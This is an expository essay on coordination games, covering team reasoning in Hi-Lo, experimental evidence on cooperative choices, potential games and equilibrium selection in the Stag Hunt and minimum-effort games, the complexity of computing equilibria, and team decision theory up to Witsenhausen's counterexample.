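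The procedure looks circular, because whether I count as a co-operator seems to depend on whether I have identified you as one, and vice versa. Regan spends much of the book arguing that it is not circular, but says relatively little about how people could carry it out. Regan's definition of adaptability also ignores any drawbacks of the procedure, such as the time it takes to find out who will co-operate.

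In *Doing Our Best*, Hayward (2023) observes that other moral people base their choices partly on what they think they ought to do. Moral reasons therefore help create the circumstances that an act utilitarian takes as given. Hayward concludes that utilitarians should accept two fundamental kinds of reason, one for individuals and one for members of a team.

### Why best responses don't select Hi

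The button game is a Hi-Lo game, in which two players gain only if they make the same choice, and one way of matching is better for both. In the usual version, they get 2 each if both choose Hi, 1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if they choose differently. *Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017) gives the example of two neighbours who enter a burning building from different sides. Two children are in one room and one child is in another, and the neighbours can rescue anyone only if they go to the same room.

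The game has one equilibrium in which both players choose Hi and another in which both choose Lo. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player chooses Hi with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of only 2/3.

Hi is a player's best response if the other player is more than 1/3 likely to choose it, but it is hard to find a reason to believe this. Each rational player has a reason to choose Hi only if they expect the other to choose it. Even if both know that they are both rational, and know that they know it, each player's expectation still depends on the other's.

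One attempted solution is to assume that the other player is equally likely to choose Hi or Lo, which gives Hi an expected payoff of 1 and Lo ½. Colman and Gold object that if this were the rational way to reason, the other player would reason the same way and choose Hi for certain, contradicting the assumption. The objection shows that rational players can't all know that this belief is correct, but a player who starts from it will still make the better choice, Hi.

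Another argument for choosing Hi is that it stands out, and people are good at coordinating on options that stand out. But this gives me a reason to choose Hi only if I already expect the other player to choose it because it stands out. Caring about the other player doesn't help either, because both players get the same payoff in each cell, so any weighted average of their payoffs leaves the game unchanged.

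### Team reasoning premise by premise

Robert Sugden, Michael Bacharach and Natalie Gold are among those who developed the theory of team reasoning, in which players ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" For Hi-Lo, the argument can run as follows:

1. The two of us form a group, and I identify with it.
2. The other player identifies with it too.
3. Our goal is to get the highest payoffs we can as a group.
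4. Choosing Hi together achieves this better than any other combination of choices.
5. Therefore, I should do my part, which is to choose Hi.

An individual reasoner must predict what the other player will do in order to choose between Hi and Lo. A team reasoner compares the four combinations of choices, which requires no prediction but does require a single best combination. In Regan's game with payoffs of 3, 4 and 0, two combinations tie for best, so team reasoning doesn't settle which of the two people should push.

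Bacharach and Sugden disagree about the second premise. In Bacharach's theory, a team reasoner needs to know only the probability that the other player identifies with the group, and uses it to maximise the group's expected payoff. Suppose the group's payoff in the running Prisoner's Dilemma is the sum of the two players' payoffs. Bacharach's team reasoner then cooperates even when the other player is certain to defect, because the sum is 9 rather than 2, although the reasoner personally gets 0. Sugden's team reasoners want everyone in the group to benefit, so they cooperate only if they have some assurance that the other player will too.

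Critics have asked what makes people identify with a group. Bacharach suggested that strong interdependence does, typically in games where some other outcome is better for everyone than an equilibrium. Frank Hindriks replied that psychologists can increase identification just by drawing attention to what people have in common, for example by telling a group of women that the study compares women with men. Bacharach admitted that interdependence doesn't always have this effect, because in a Prisoner's Dilemma the fear of a double-cross may push players back to individual reasoning.

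A more basic objection is that nobody can rationally choose to identify with a group. Asking whether it is good for me assumes that I am the one deciding, and asking whether it is good for us assumes that we are. Colman (2022), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, accepts this point. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue only that choosing the outcome that is best for all can be rational for someone who identifies with the group. A rational player who doesn't identify with the group still has no reason to choose Hi.

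### What should the team want?

In Hi-Lo, any sensible goal favours Hi. The choice of goal matters more when interests conflict. Karpus and Radzvilas (2017), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, consider this Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A team that maximises the total payoff would have player 1 defect and player 2 cooperate, which leaves player 2 with nothing. The Pareto standard doesn't require comparing the players' payoffs, as maximising the total does, but it can't rank the outcomes where only one player defects against mutual cooperation.

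Sugden proposes that a team should seek mutual benefit. Each player must contribute to the result and get more than their maximin payoff, which is the most they can guarantee whatever the others do. This protects player 2, who can guarantee 1 by defecting. But in Hi-Lo the maximin payoff in pure strategies is 0, so both choosing Lo also counts as mutually beneficial, and the criterion alone doesn't select Hi.

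Karpus and Radzvilas go further and measure how much advantage each outcome brings. They use each player's individual advantage to measure mutual advantage, and the team aims for the outcome where mutual advantage is greatest. One way to do this without comparing payoffs between players is to express each player's result as a fraction of the distance from that player's maximin payoff to their best payoff, then choose the outcome where the smaller fraction is highest. In the game above, mutual cooperation gives player 1 a quarter of the possible gain and player 2 half. In every other cell, at least one player gains nothing or loses, so the team cooperates. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by 1,000 leaves the fractions unchanged.

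Such a measure still treats a quarter of one player's possible gain as comparable to a quarter of the other's. Karpus and Radzvilas distinguish this comparison of advantages from a comparison of payoffs. Comparing advantages requires a weaker assumption, but someone who cares about total welfare could reject it.

### Is team reasoning only a change of payoffs?

Karpus and Radzvilas argue that ordinary game theory can't capture team reasoning by changing the payoffs, because Hi-Lo is still Hi-Lo after each player is given the team's payoffs. Changing the payoffs would be enough if team reasoning only meant wanting different things.

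Duijf (2021) agrees in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* that the familiar changes fail. Aversion to inequality has no effect in Hi-Lo, because the payoffs are always equal. Weighing the other player's payoff only rescales the payoffs. Returning kindness for kindness doesn't help either. When both choose Lo, neither is being unkind, since switching alone would only hurt the other.

But Duijf finds another change that does work. Suppose people also care about the group actions they take part in. Player i's payoff becomes

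γ × (own original payoff) + δ × (highest team payoff compatible with i's own choice),

where γ and δ are weights of zero or more. With team payoffs equal to the original ones, player 1's payoffs in Hi-Lo are then:

| Player 1's payoff | Player 2 chooses Hi | Player 2 chooses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Hi | 2γ + 2δ | 2δ |
| Player 1 chooses Lo | δ | γ + δ |

The new term depends only on the player's own choice, so it acts as a bonus of δ for choosing Hi. If δ is greater than γ, Hi is better whatever the other player does, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose Hi. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, with the total as the team's payoff, cooperation also becomes dominant when δ is greater than γ. More generally, Duijf proves that if γ is zero and δ is positive, then in any game with a single best combination of choices for the group, that combination is the only equilibrium.

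Colman replies that this imitates team reasoning without being team reasoning, because the agent is still an individual who maximises an individual payoff. Colman also points out that payoffs in game theory are supposed to include everything the players care about. If the payoffs in Hi-Lo already do, adding a bonus solves a different game. Duijf avoids this objection by starting from material payoffs, such as money. Colman also finds the motive implausible, because a player who chooses Lo while the other chooses Hi would have to value the result as if they had taken part in both players choosing Lo.

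Colman's last argument is that such imitation is too easy. An analyst can imitate any theory that predicts a particular combination of strategies by giving every player the function described earlier, which is 1 at that combination and 0 elsewhere. But nobody would conclude that the theory is "really" about these payoffs. In the proof, Colman mistakenly states that this function makes both players choosing Hi the only equilibrium in Hi-Lo, when both choosing Lo is also an equilibrium. Giving each player a payoff of 1 for playing their own part of the combination, whatever the others do, fixes the proof without changing the argument.

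Duijf's formula is less trivial than Colman's because it applies to new games without being given the predicted choices. But applying it requires finding the team's best combination of choices, which is the central step of team reasoning. Duijf concedes that if team payoffs can come only from team reasoning, then the formula depends on team reasoning. Changing the payoffs can therefore reproduce the choices, as Duijf argues, but Colman is right that this doesn't make the payoff explanation the same as team reasoning.

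Another alternative is to replace the usual definition of equilibrium with Berge equilibrium, in which players choose the strategies that are best for one another instead of for themselves. Mutual cooperation in the running game qualifies, because each player's cooperation gives the other 6 instead of 0. But in Hi-Lo, what is best for one player is best for both, so both choosing Hi and both choosing Lo are Berge equilibria.

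### What people choose, and what it reveals

In experiments, people choose Hi more than 90% of the time. Karpus and Radzvilas cite a study by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues that used two versions of the game. Matching on Hi paid 10 in both, while matching on Lo paid 9 in one and 1 in the other.

Hi-Lo can't distinguish team reasoning from equilibrium play, because both players choosing Hi is an equilibrium. *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) therefore used games with a single equilibrium and another outcome that was better for both players. The same 81 people, mostly students, played for real money in two experiments.

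In the first experiment, participants read four short stories and chose among five ways to assign money to themselves and an anonymous partner. Each person received the sum of what the two had assigned to them. One option gave the pair the highest total, and another gave the chooser the most and was therefore the equilibrium strategy.

| Story | Cost to chooser of the team option | Gain to partner | Chose team option | Chose equilibrium option |
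|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising funds for charity | £1 | £2 | 59% | 35% |
| Campaigning against a GM crop site | £2 | £3 | 49% | 36% |
| Prize draw | £1 | £4 | 23% | 54% |
| Online poker | £1 | £3 | 22% | 59% |

The costs and gains are those of choosing the team option over the equilibrium option. For the crop site, the difference between the last two columns was not statistically significant. Generosity could explain a choice of the team option in any one story, because that option always gains the partner more than it costs the chooser. But if people gave their partner's money the same weight in every story, the team option would have been most popular in the prize draw, where the partner gains £4 for each £1 the chooser gives up. It was far more popular in the charity and campaign stories, so the setting must have affected either how people reasoned or how much they cared about their partner.

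The second experiment used five games without stories, each with three strategies. The last column of the table gives the best reply to a player who picks at random.

| Game | Team strategy | Equilibrium strategy | Third strategy | Best reply to a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 15% | 32% | Third |
| 2 | 57% | 40% | 4% | Equilibrium |
| 3 | 56% | 5% | 40% | Team or third |
| 4 | 86% | 7% | 6% | Team |
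| 5 | 54% | 46% | 0% | Equilibrium |

A majority chose the team strategy in every game, though its lead over the equilibrium strategy was not statistically significant in games 2 and 5. The most lopsided result, in game 4, is weak evidence for team reasoning, because a player who thought only one step ahead would make the same choice. Game 5 is a better test because the equilibrium strategy gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and 54% still rejected it.

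Participants also stated what they expected their partner to do. Depending on the game, 76% to 88% of those who chose the team strategy expected their partner to choose it too. In every game, the best reply to that expectation would have paid them £1 more, so most of these people were not trying to maximise their own money.

These choices don't show that the players were reasoning as a team. The payoffs in the tables are money, and if players valued their partner's money half as much as their own, the team outcome would be an equilibrium in all five games. In game 5, the original equilibrium would also remain, so concern for the partner would not by itself explain why players chose the better of the two. Colman and Gold acknowledge that the results don't rule out other explanations.

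Several rival theories also predict Hi in Hi-Lo. Someone who chooses Hi may be treating the other player's choice as random, expecting the other player to choose as they do, choosing as if the other player could foresee their choice, or working out what the two would have agreed on if they could talk.

Experiments comparing team reasoning with rival theories have had mixed results, according to Colman and Gold's review. Of two experiments by Bardsley and colleagues, one favoured team reasoning and the other favoured cognitive hierarchy theory, in which people assume their opponents think fewer steps ahead than they do and respond accordingly. In a 2014 study of games with no outcome that was best for both players, the theory that people respond as if their opponent chooses at random predicted choices best, although team reasoning also explained some of them. David Butler's results fitted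 team reasoning in general, but the proportion of team choices did not vary between games as Bacharach's model predicts.

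## Which equilibrium players reach when a common function exists

People who play a Hi-Lo game once have to reach an equilibrium by reasoning. If they play it many times, they can also reach one by adjusting to what the others do. When the game has a potential function, every player who improves their own payoff also raises the value of that function. Play can still end at different equilibria, depending on where it starts and how the players respond.

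### Why improvement stops, and where

Suppose the players of a finite game with a potential P take turns, and each one switches strategy only if the switch raises their own payoff. Every switch then raises P, so the players never return to an earlier combination of strategies. There are finitely many combinations, so the switching must stop, which Monderer and Shapley called the finite improvement property. It can stop only where no player gains by switching alone, which is a pure equilibrium.

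The stopping point may be only a local maximum of P, as in the Stag Hunt, where catching a stag takes both hunters but either can catch a hare alone. In *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) traces the game to an example by Rousseau.

| Payoffs; potential | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 4, 4; P = 1 | 0, 3; P = 0 |
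| Player 1 hunts hare | 3, 0; P = 0 | 3, 3; P = 3 |

If both hunters are hunting stag and one switches to hare, that hunter loses 1, so the potential P falls from 1 to 0. The other hunter then gains 3 by also switching, so P rises to 3. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria. Total welfare is highest when both hunt stag (8 against 6), but P is highest when both hunt hare.

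Hunters who both start with the stag stay there, at a local maximum of P, and are better off than if they both hunted hare. If they start with different animals, each would switch to the other's, so the result depends on who moves first. If both switch at once, they trade places, and this can repeat forever. The finite improvement property therefore depends on the players taking turns.

### Risk dominance

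The potential is higher when both players hunt hare than when both hunt stag because it reflects what a player loses by deviating alone. A player loses 3 by leaving the joint hare hunt, but only 1 by leaving the joint stag hunt. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other player is at least 3/4 likely to do the same.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten turned this kind of comparison into a criterion called risk dominance. For two players with two strategies each, they multiply the players' losses from deviating alone at each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. In the Stag Hunt, the products are 9 for hare and 1 for stag.

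If a two-player, two-action game has an exact potential P and two strict equilibria, where any lone deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff, then the equilibrium that maximises P is the risk-dominant one. Call the equilibria A and B, and suppose P is higher at A. Player 1 deviating from A leads to the same cell as player 2 deviating from B. Each deviating player's loss equals the drop in P, so player 1 loses more by leaving A than player 2 loses by leaving B. The same holds with the players' roles reversed, so the product of the two players' losses is larger at A, which makes A risk-dominant.

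Milchtaich (2023), in *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games*, describes the difference in P between two combinations as the players' overall incentive to move from one to the other. When two hunters switch from stag to hare one after the other, the first loses 1 and the second gains 3, so their overall incentive is 2. But they may not switch, because whoever goes first loses by switching.

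### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, players respond optimally to the frequencies of the others' past choices. Monderer and Shapley proved that in every finite team game these frequencies approach the set of equilibria. The result extends to games with a weighted potential, because they have the same best responses as a team game.

Which equilibrium the players approach depends on their early experience. Suppose each hunter has seen the other hunt stag in 7 of the last 10 rounds. That is less than 3/4, so both hunt hare. This lowers the frequency of stag further, and they never hunt stag again. If the count had been 8 out of 10, both would have hunted stag from then on. The potential maximiser's only special feature here is that players approach it from a wider range of beliefs.

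The frequencies can also approach an equilibrium while the players keep failing to coordinate. The earlier team game pays two people 1 each if they attend the same concert and 0 otherwise. Suppose person 1 starts with a slight expectation, worth half an observation, that person 2 will choose Bach, and person 2 starts with an equally slight expectation that person 1 will choose Stravinsky. They go to different concerts. What each has just seen the other do outweighs the initial expectation, so both switch and miss each other again. This repeats in every round. Each person attends both concerts equally often, as in the mixed equilibrium, but they never meet, whereas in that equilibrium they would meet half the time.

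Such cases appear to be exceptional. According to Swenson and colleagues, a continuous-time version of fictitious play reaches pure equilibria in almost all games with a weighted potential, from almost all starting points. *Monte Carlo Fictitious Play for Finding Pure Nash Equilibria* notes that ordinary fictitious play can need exponentially many rounds to reach an equilibrium in team games, and offers a randomised variant that finds a pure equilibrium in finite time with probability one.

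### Log-linear response and the potential maximiser

Small mistakes can free players from a local maximum. Lawrence Blume studied log-linear response, the rule described earlier as logit dynamics, in which a higher β means fewer mistakes. In the Stag Hunt, its long-run probabilities, which are proportional to exp(βP(s)), give the following proportions of time:

| β | Both hunt stag | Different animals | Both hunt hare |
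|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 11% | 8% | 81% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 97.7% |

As β grows, the players spend nearly all their time at the potential maximiser, or divide it among the maximisers if there are several. This is a reason to expect both hunters to choose hare, but it depends on every player using the same β and on only one player revising at a time. With β = 1, the hunters hunt different animals about 25% of the time if both revise at every step, compared with 8% if they revise one at a time.

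Play can also take a long time to settle into its long-run pattern. Hunters who start by both hunting the stag need about 300 revisions on average before they first both hunt hare if β = 5, and about 44,000 if β = 10. Switching from both hunting hare to both hunting the stag takes about 6.5 million revisions at β = 5. A high β makes the long-run prediction sharper but less relevant to people who will play only a few dozen rounds.

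*A Gibbsian approach to potential game theory* (2005) shows that play also settles into a Gibbs distribution when players choose numbers instead of picking from a list. In its model, each player gradually adjusts in the direction that raises the potential, with normally distributed random disturbances.

### Robustness to doubts about payoffs

Another argument for the potential maximiser does not rely on learning. Suppose the hunters are almost, but not completely, certain that both have the payoffs in the table. Chance picks a whole number k, starting from 0, with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ, where ε is tiny. Player 1's payoffs differ from the table only if k = 0, in which case hare is player 1's best choice whatever player 2 does. Player 1 is told which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains k, and player 2 is told which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, … contains it.

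If k = 0, player 1 hunts hare. If player 2 learns that k is 0 or 1, then 0 is slightly more likely, so player 1 hunts hare with a probability above one half. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter joins in with probability at least 3/4, so player 2 hunts hare as well. If player 1 learns that k is 1 or 2, then 1 is slightly more likely. Player 2 hunts hare when k is 1, so player 1 does too. The same argument applies to each later pair in turn, so both hunters always choose hare, however small ε is.

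Hunting stag doesn't spread in this way. If player 1 were instead certain to hunt stag when k = 0, player 2, after learning that k is 0 or 1, would be only slightly more than 50% confident that player 1 will hunt stag. That is not enough for player 2 to hunt stag too.

Takashi Ui showed in 2001 that this advantage holds for any unique potential maximiser. If the players have the original payoffs with high probability, and some of them have a dominant strategy otherwise, there is an equilibrium in which they play the potential maximiser with high probability. Deligkas and colleagues mention both this robustness and the long-run results on noisy play when they introduce the potential maximiser, but neither result implies that the hunters are better off hunting hares.

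### When every equilibrium is a maximiser

Abraham Neyman showed that the problem of selecting an equilibrium does not arise when each player chooses from a convex set, such as an interval, and the potential P is smooth and concave. Concave means that the value of P halfway between any two points is at least the average of its values at those points.

Let s be an equilibrium and t any other combination. No player i can raise P by moving slightly from sᵢ towards tᵢ, so the slope of P in each of these directions is zero or negative. Because P is smooth, its slope from s towards t is the sum of those slopes, so it is also zero or negative. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so P(t) cannot exceed P(s). Every equilibrium therefore maximises P, and if P is strictly concave there is only one. P is strictly concave in the earlier oligopoly with a price of 12 − Q and no production costs,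 so outputs of 4 each are its only equilibrium.

Smoothness and concavity both matter. With mixed strategies, the Stag Hunt's potential is smooth but not concave, because it is low between its two peaks. If two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and each receives min(x, y), their shared payoff function is concave but has a kink where x = y. Theholdout at (0, 0) is then an equilibrium because neither player can raise the minimum alone, even though each would receive 1 at (1, 1).

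A kink is harmless if it is in a part of the potential that depends on only one player's choice. In *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026) study players who share a collective benefit and also have individual rewards, which they may perceive with bias. They find that the equilibria and the potential maximisers coincide as long as the collective benefit is smooth. When there are several maximisers, they select one by adding a small strictly concave term to everyone's payoff. The selected point is an approximate equilibrium of the original game, because no player can gain more by deviating than the added term can change their payoff.

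### Minimum-effort experiments

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested a game whose potential has just this sort of kink. Each player in a group chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60.

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned only $0.10. The players could not communicate, but after each round they learned the lowest effort in their group.

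Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and all players prefer the equilibrium with an effort of 7. To find the potential, write a for the reward per unit of the lowest effort and b for the cost per unit of one's own. Then

P = a × (lowest effort) − b × (sum of all efforts).

If all n players choose effort e, the potential P is (a − nb)e, which is highest at e = 7 if b is below a/n and at e = 1 if b is above a/n. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.10, b equals a/n for two players, so all seven equilibria have the same potential. In any larger group, the potential is highest at e = 1.

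In one treatment, effort was free, so everyone received the same payoff. This made it a true common-payoff game, with its potential highest at 7. The table shows the results, as Crawford reports them, next to where the potential is highest.

| Group | Cost of effort | Potential highest at | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 players | $0.10 | 1 | 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
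| The same groups, free effort | $0 | 7 | 84% chose 7 at first, 96% by round 5 |
| The same groups, cost restored | $0.10 | 1 | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
| Pairs, new partner each round | $0.10 | Any shared effort | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner | $0.10 | Any shared effort | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |

Players in the large groups had just shown one another that they could coordinate on 7, but when effort became costly again they dropped to the lowest level faster than before. The size of the groups makes this less puzzling. A player who chooses between 7 and 1 should pick 7 only if the chance that *everyone* else picks 7 is at least one half. In a pair, the partner therefore has to be at least 50% likely to pick 7, but with 13 to 15 others who choose independently, each of them has to be about 95% likely to.

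The potential fits these results well, but so do simpler explanations. An effort of 1 guarantees $0.70, which makes it the safest choice when effort is costly. When effort is free, choosing 7 can never lower a player's payoff. This also explains why players had so little trouble coordinating in the common-payoff treatment, even though "everyone chooses 1" is still an equilibrium there. In Hi-Lo, by contrast, choosing Hi can lower a player's payoff.

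The pairs are more informative because safety still favours 1, whereas the potential favours no equilibrium over another. Players who changed partners drifted without a clear direction, which fits the potential. Pairs who stayed together did much better than either idea suggests. They could hope to influence each other's later choices, and the potential of a single round does not account for that.

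Crawford explains the effect of group size by supposing that successful choices spread. In a simplified game, high effort pays 2 if everyone else in the group chooses it and 0 otherwise, while low effort always pays 1. If the whole population plays as one group, a single low-effort player makes high effort the worse choice for everyone else. If people meet in random pairs, high effort remains the better choice as long as more than half the population chooses it.

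Large groups also did not always fall to the lowest effort level. In related experiments, players in groups of nine were paid according to the group's median effort instead of its minimum, and lost money by being far from the median. With a few minor exceptions, these groups settled on the equilibrium determined by their first-round median. This may be because one cautious player cannot pull down the median, but Devetag and Ortmann point out in *When and Why?* that the penalties for deviating also differed between the two games, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using the median.

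### Later tests, communication and group identity

Devetag and Ortmann review the experiments that followed. Several teams again found that effort fell to the lowest level in groups of 6 to 14. Others raised the reward for joint high effort or lowered its cost, and both changes produced more high effort. The potential explains this because these changes raise a or lower b, but ordinary equilibrium analysis does not, since every shared effort level remains an equilibrium for any cost between 0 and a. Longer experiments and a finer choice of effort levels also helped, perhaps because players could try small increases without losing much.

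Russell Cooper and co-authors used a Stag Hunt that paid each player 1,000 for hunting stag together, 800 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. A player who deviates alone loses 200 when both hunt stag and 800 when both hunt hare, so the potential is highest when both hunt hare. Without communication, players often failed to reach the better equilibrium, in which both hunt stag. Letting both players send messages before play eliminated this problem, although the messages changed neither the payoffs nor the potential.

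Another study in the review found that players responded to changes in risk dominance but not to changes in how much better the best equilibrium was. Yet in every treatment they chose the strategy of the best equilibrium more than half the time. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. That seems fair for coordination in general, but large groups still tend to fail in minimum-effort games when effort is costly and players can't communicate.

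Chen and Chen, in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, tested whether a shared group identity could change which equilibrium players reach. They chose payoffs for which players without a group identity ended up choosing low effort. Players with a salient group identity learned to coordinate on high effort with members of their own group.

Concern for fellow members can move the potential maximiser. Suppose each player gives weight α to the others' average payoff and 1 − α to their own. The reward for the lowest effort is the same for everyone, so it keeps its full weight, but the player's own effort cost is multiplied by 1 − α. The others' costs are opponent-only terms, so they don't affect the potential. The potential is therefore highest at 7 when (1 − α)b is below a/n. With Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's costs, any positive α is enough in a pair, but α must exceed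 6/7 in a group of 14. Group identity may also make players more optimistic about one another, which would favour higher effort without changing the potential.

### Symmetric teams

Designers of identical robots or programs often give every copy the same strategy. This restricts the team but also rules out some poor results. Scott Emmons and co-authors proved in 2022 that, in team games with interchangeable players, a common strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no small change made by everyone together improves the shared payoff. No single player can then improve the payoff by deviating, even by a large amount.

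To see why, suppose all n players use the mixed strategy x, and one of them could raise the shared payoff by g by switching to y. If everyone instead uses y with a small probability ε and x otherwise, the chance that exactly one player uses y is about nε, so the expected payoff rises by about nεg. The probability that two or more players use y is of order ε², which is too small to cancel this gain. So the team could improve by a small joint change, which contradicts the assumption.

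Regan's two-person button game shows both the theorem and its limits. It pays 3 if both people push their buttons, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. If each pushes with probability p, the expected payoff is 8p − 5p², which is highest at p = 0.8, where it equals 3.2. When one person pushes with that probability, the other's expected payoff is 3.2 whether they push or not, so both pushing with probability 0.8 is an equilibrium.

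But this mixed optimum is unstable if the two players can use different strategies. If one raises the probability of pushing by δ and the other lowers it by δ, the payoff rises to 3.2 + 5δ². Two learning programs that start with almost the same strategy can therefore drift apart until one always pushes and the other never does, which gives a payoff of 4. Emmons and co-authors show that, except in games with coincidental payoffs, every mixed symmetric local optimum is unstable in this way. The shared payoff is linear in each player's own probabilities, so if it curves downwards when players change together, it must curve upwards when they change differently in some way. Pure optima don't have this weakness, because any small change away from them lowers the payoff in proportion to its size.

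A pure optimum can be stable and still be poor. In Hi-Lo, both players choosing Lo is a symmetric local optimum, because a small shift by both towards Hi mostly produces mismatches.

### How hard equilibria and maxima are to compute

If a game is written out as a complete table, a computer can find the highest potential or welfare by checking every cell. But with 50 players who have two actions each, the table has about 10¹⁵ cells. Researchers therefore describe large games more briefly, for instance by a road network and its travel times, and study how computing time grows with the length of that description.

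Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is a problem in the class PLS (polynomial local search). In these problems, a computer can quickly check whether a candidate has a better neighbour, and the task is to find a candidate with no better neighbour. Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved in 2004 that the congestion problem is PLS-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in the class. The finite improvement property guarantees that players who keep making improving switches will reach an equilibrium, but the number of switches can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

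A mixed equilibrium can be easier to find, since every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one. In general games, finding a mixed equilibrium is complete for a different class, PPAD, which covers problems whose solutions exist by a fixed-point-like argument. In potential games, the problem is in both PLS and PPAD. The overlap of these two classes is CLS (continuous local search), which includes finding a point where gradient descent stops. Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2021 that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is CLS-complete. Abheek Ghosh and Alexandros Hollender later proved the same for finding a symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric two-player team game.

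How hard it is to find the highest point of the potential, rather than a local one, depends on how the players affect one another. Deligkas and colleagues give an efficient method for networks of people who want to match their neighbours. It finds a minimum cut, which splits a network by removing links with the least total weight. If neighbours want to differ, finding either the potential maximiser or the welfare maximiser is NP-hard. They ask whether an outcome this hard to compute is a plausible prediction of what people will do.

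Suppose everyone in a network picks one of two radio channels and gets 1 for each neighbour on the other channel. The number of links between people on different channels is an exact potential, and total welfare is twice that number. Every improving switch adds at least one such link, so the players reach an equilibrium after no more switches than there are links. In that equilibrium, at least half of each person's neighbours are on the other channel, so welfare is at least half the maximum. Finding the maximum is the NP-hard problem known as maximum cut.

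## Private information, different beliefs and disagreement about welfare

The team games so far have assumed that every player knows the whole payoff table. In most organisations, people who want the same thing still know different things. A salesperson knows what customers are asking for, and a factory manager knows what the machines can make. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed their theory of teams in the 1950s and 1960s to study such differences in knowledge. In their 1972 book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, a team has one objective and shared beliefs about how likely each state of the world is, but its members control different actions and receive different information.

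### Person-by-person optimality

Each member of a team chooses a decision rule, which assigns an action to every signal the member might receive. The rules are person-by-person optimal if no member can raise the team's expected payoff by changing only their own rule. Ui points out that such sets of rules are exactly the equilibria of the team game with private information. The best set of rules is always person-by-person optimal, but so are some poor ones, such as both players always choosing Lo in Hi-Lo.

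Radner gave conditions in 1962 under which this problem disappears. In every state, the shared payoff must be a smooth, concave function of the members' actions. The expected payoff must have an upper limit, and small changes to the rules must leave it finite. Any rules that no member can improve by a small change are then optimal for the whole team. The reason is the same as in Neyman's result on concave potentials, except that the players choose rules instead of numbers.

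If the payoff is also quadratic, and the signals and unknown quantities have a joint normal distribution, the optimal rules are unique and linear. Suppose two managers choose how far to expand, a₁ and a₂, where negative numbers mean cutting back. Demand differs from its usual level by θ, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and both managers want to maximise

2θ(a₁ + a₂) − a₁² − a₂² + a₁a₂.

Manager i sees only a signal ηᵢ, which is θ plus an independent error with variance 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives manager 1's best action:

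a₁ = (expected θ) + ½ × (expected a₂).

Half the variance of a signal is error, so manager 1 expects both θ and the other manager's signal to be η₁/2. If each manager multiplies their signal by b, the best b satisfies b = ½ + b/4, so b = 2/3. By Radner's theorem, no other pair of rules, however complicated, does better. The team's expected payoff is 4/3, compared with 4 if both managers knew θ.

If the two managers saw the same signal, b would be 1 and the expected payoff would be 2. They would know no more about θ, but they could predict each other perfectly. Jacques Crémer showed in 1990 that shared information of this kind is better than independent information exactly when raising one member's action makes raising the other's more valuable. If the last term in the payoff were −a₁a₂, shared signals would yield 2/3 and independent signals 4/5, because a shared error would make both managers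 overreact.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Radner's theorem requires that no member's action affects what another member observes. Hans Witsenhausen published an example in 1968 that shows what can happen when this condition fails. In the standard version, player 1 sees a number x, which has mean 0 and variance 25, and chooses an amount u to add to it. Player 2 sees x + u plus noise with variance 1 and has to estimate x + u. The team's loss is 0.04u² plus the square of player 2's estimation error.

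If player 1 does nothing, the expected cost is about 0.962. The best linear rules reduce it only to 0.96. Under these rules, player 1 removes either about 4% or about 96% of x, and player 2 multiplies the observation by a constant. Neither player can lower the cost by changing only their own rule, even to a nonlinear one, so both pairs of rules are person-by-person optimal.

But the players can do much better by changing their rules together. Suppose player 1 moves every positive x to 4 and every negative x to −4, and player 2 guesses 4 or −4 according to the sign of the observation. The moves cost about 0.363 on average, and player 2 is wrong only if the error exceeds 4 in the opposite direction, which adds less than 0.011. Zhu and Başar (2026) give these figures in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* and note that nobody knows a closed-form solution.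 They also add a third player to the chain and find three local optima among linear rules alone, with costs of about 0.90, 0.96 and 0.96.

Player 1's action both changes the number and gives player 2 information about it. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) explains that dynamic programming, the usual method of working backwards one step at a time, doesn't apply here because player 2 doesn't know what player 1 saw. Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu showed in 1972 that linear rules are optimal again in teams with quadratic payoffs and normal distributions if every player whose observation depends on an earlier player's action also knows what that earlier player knew.

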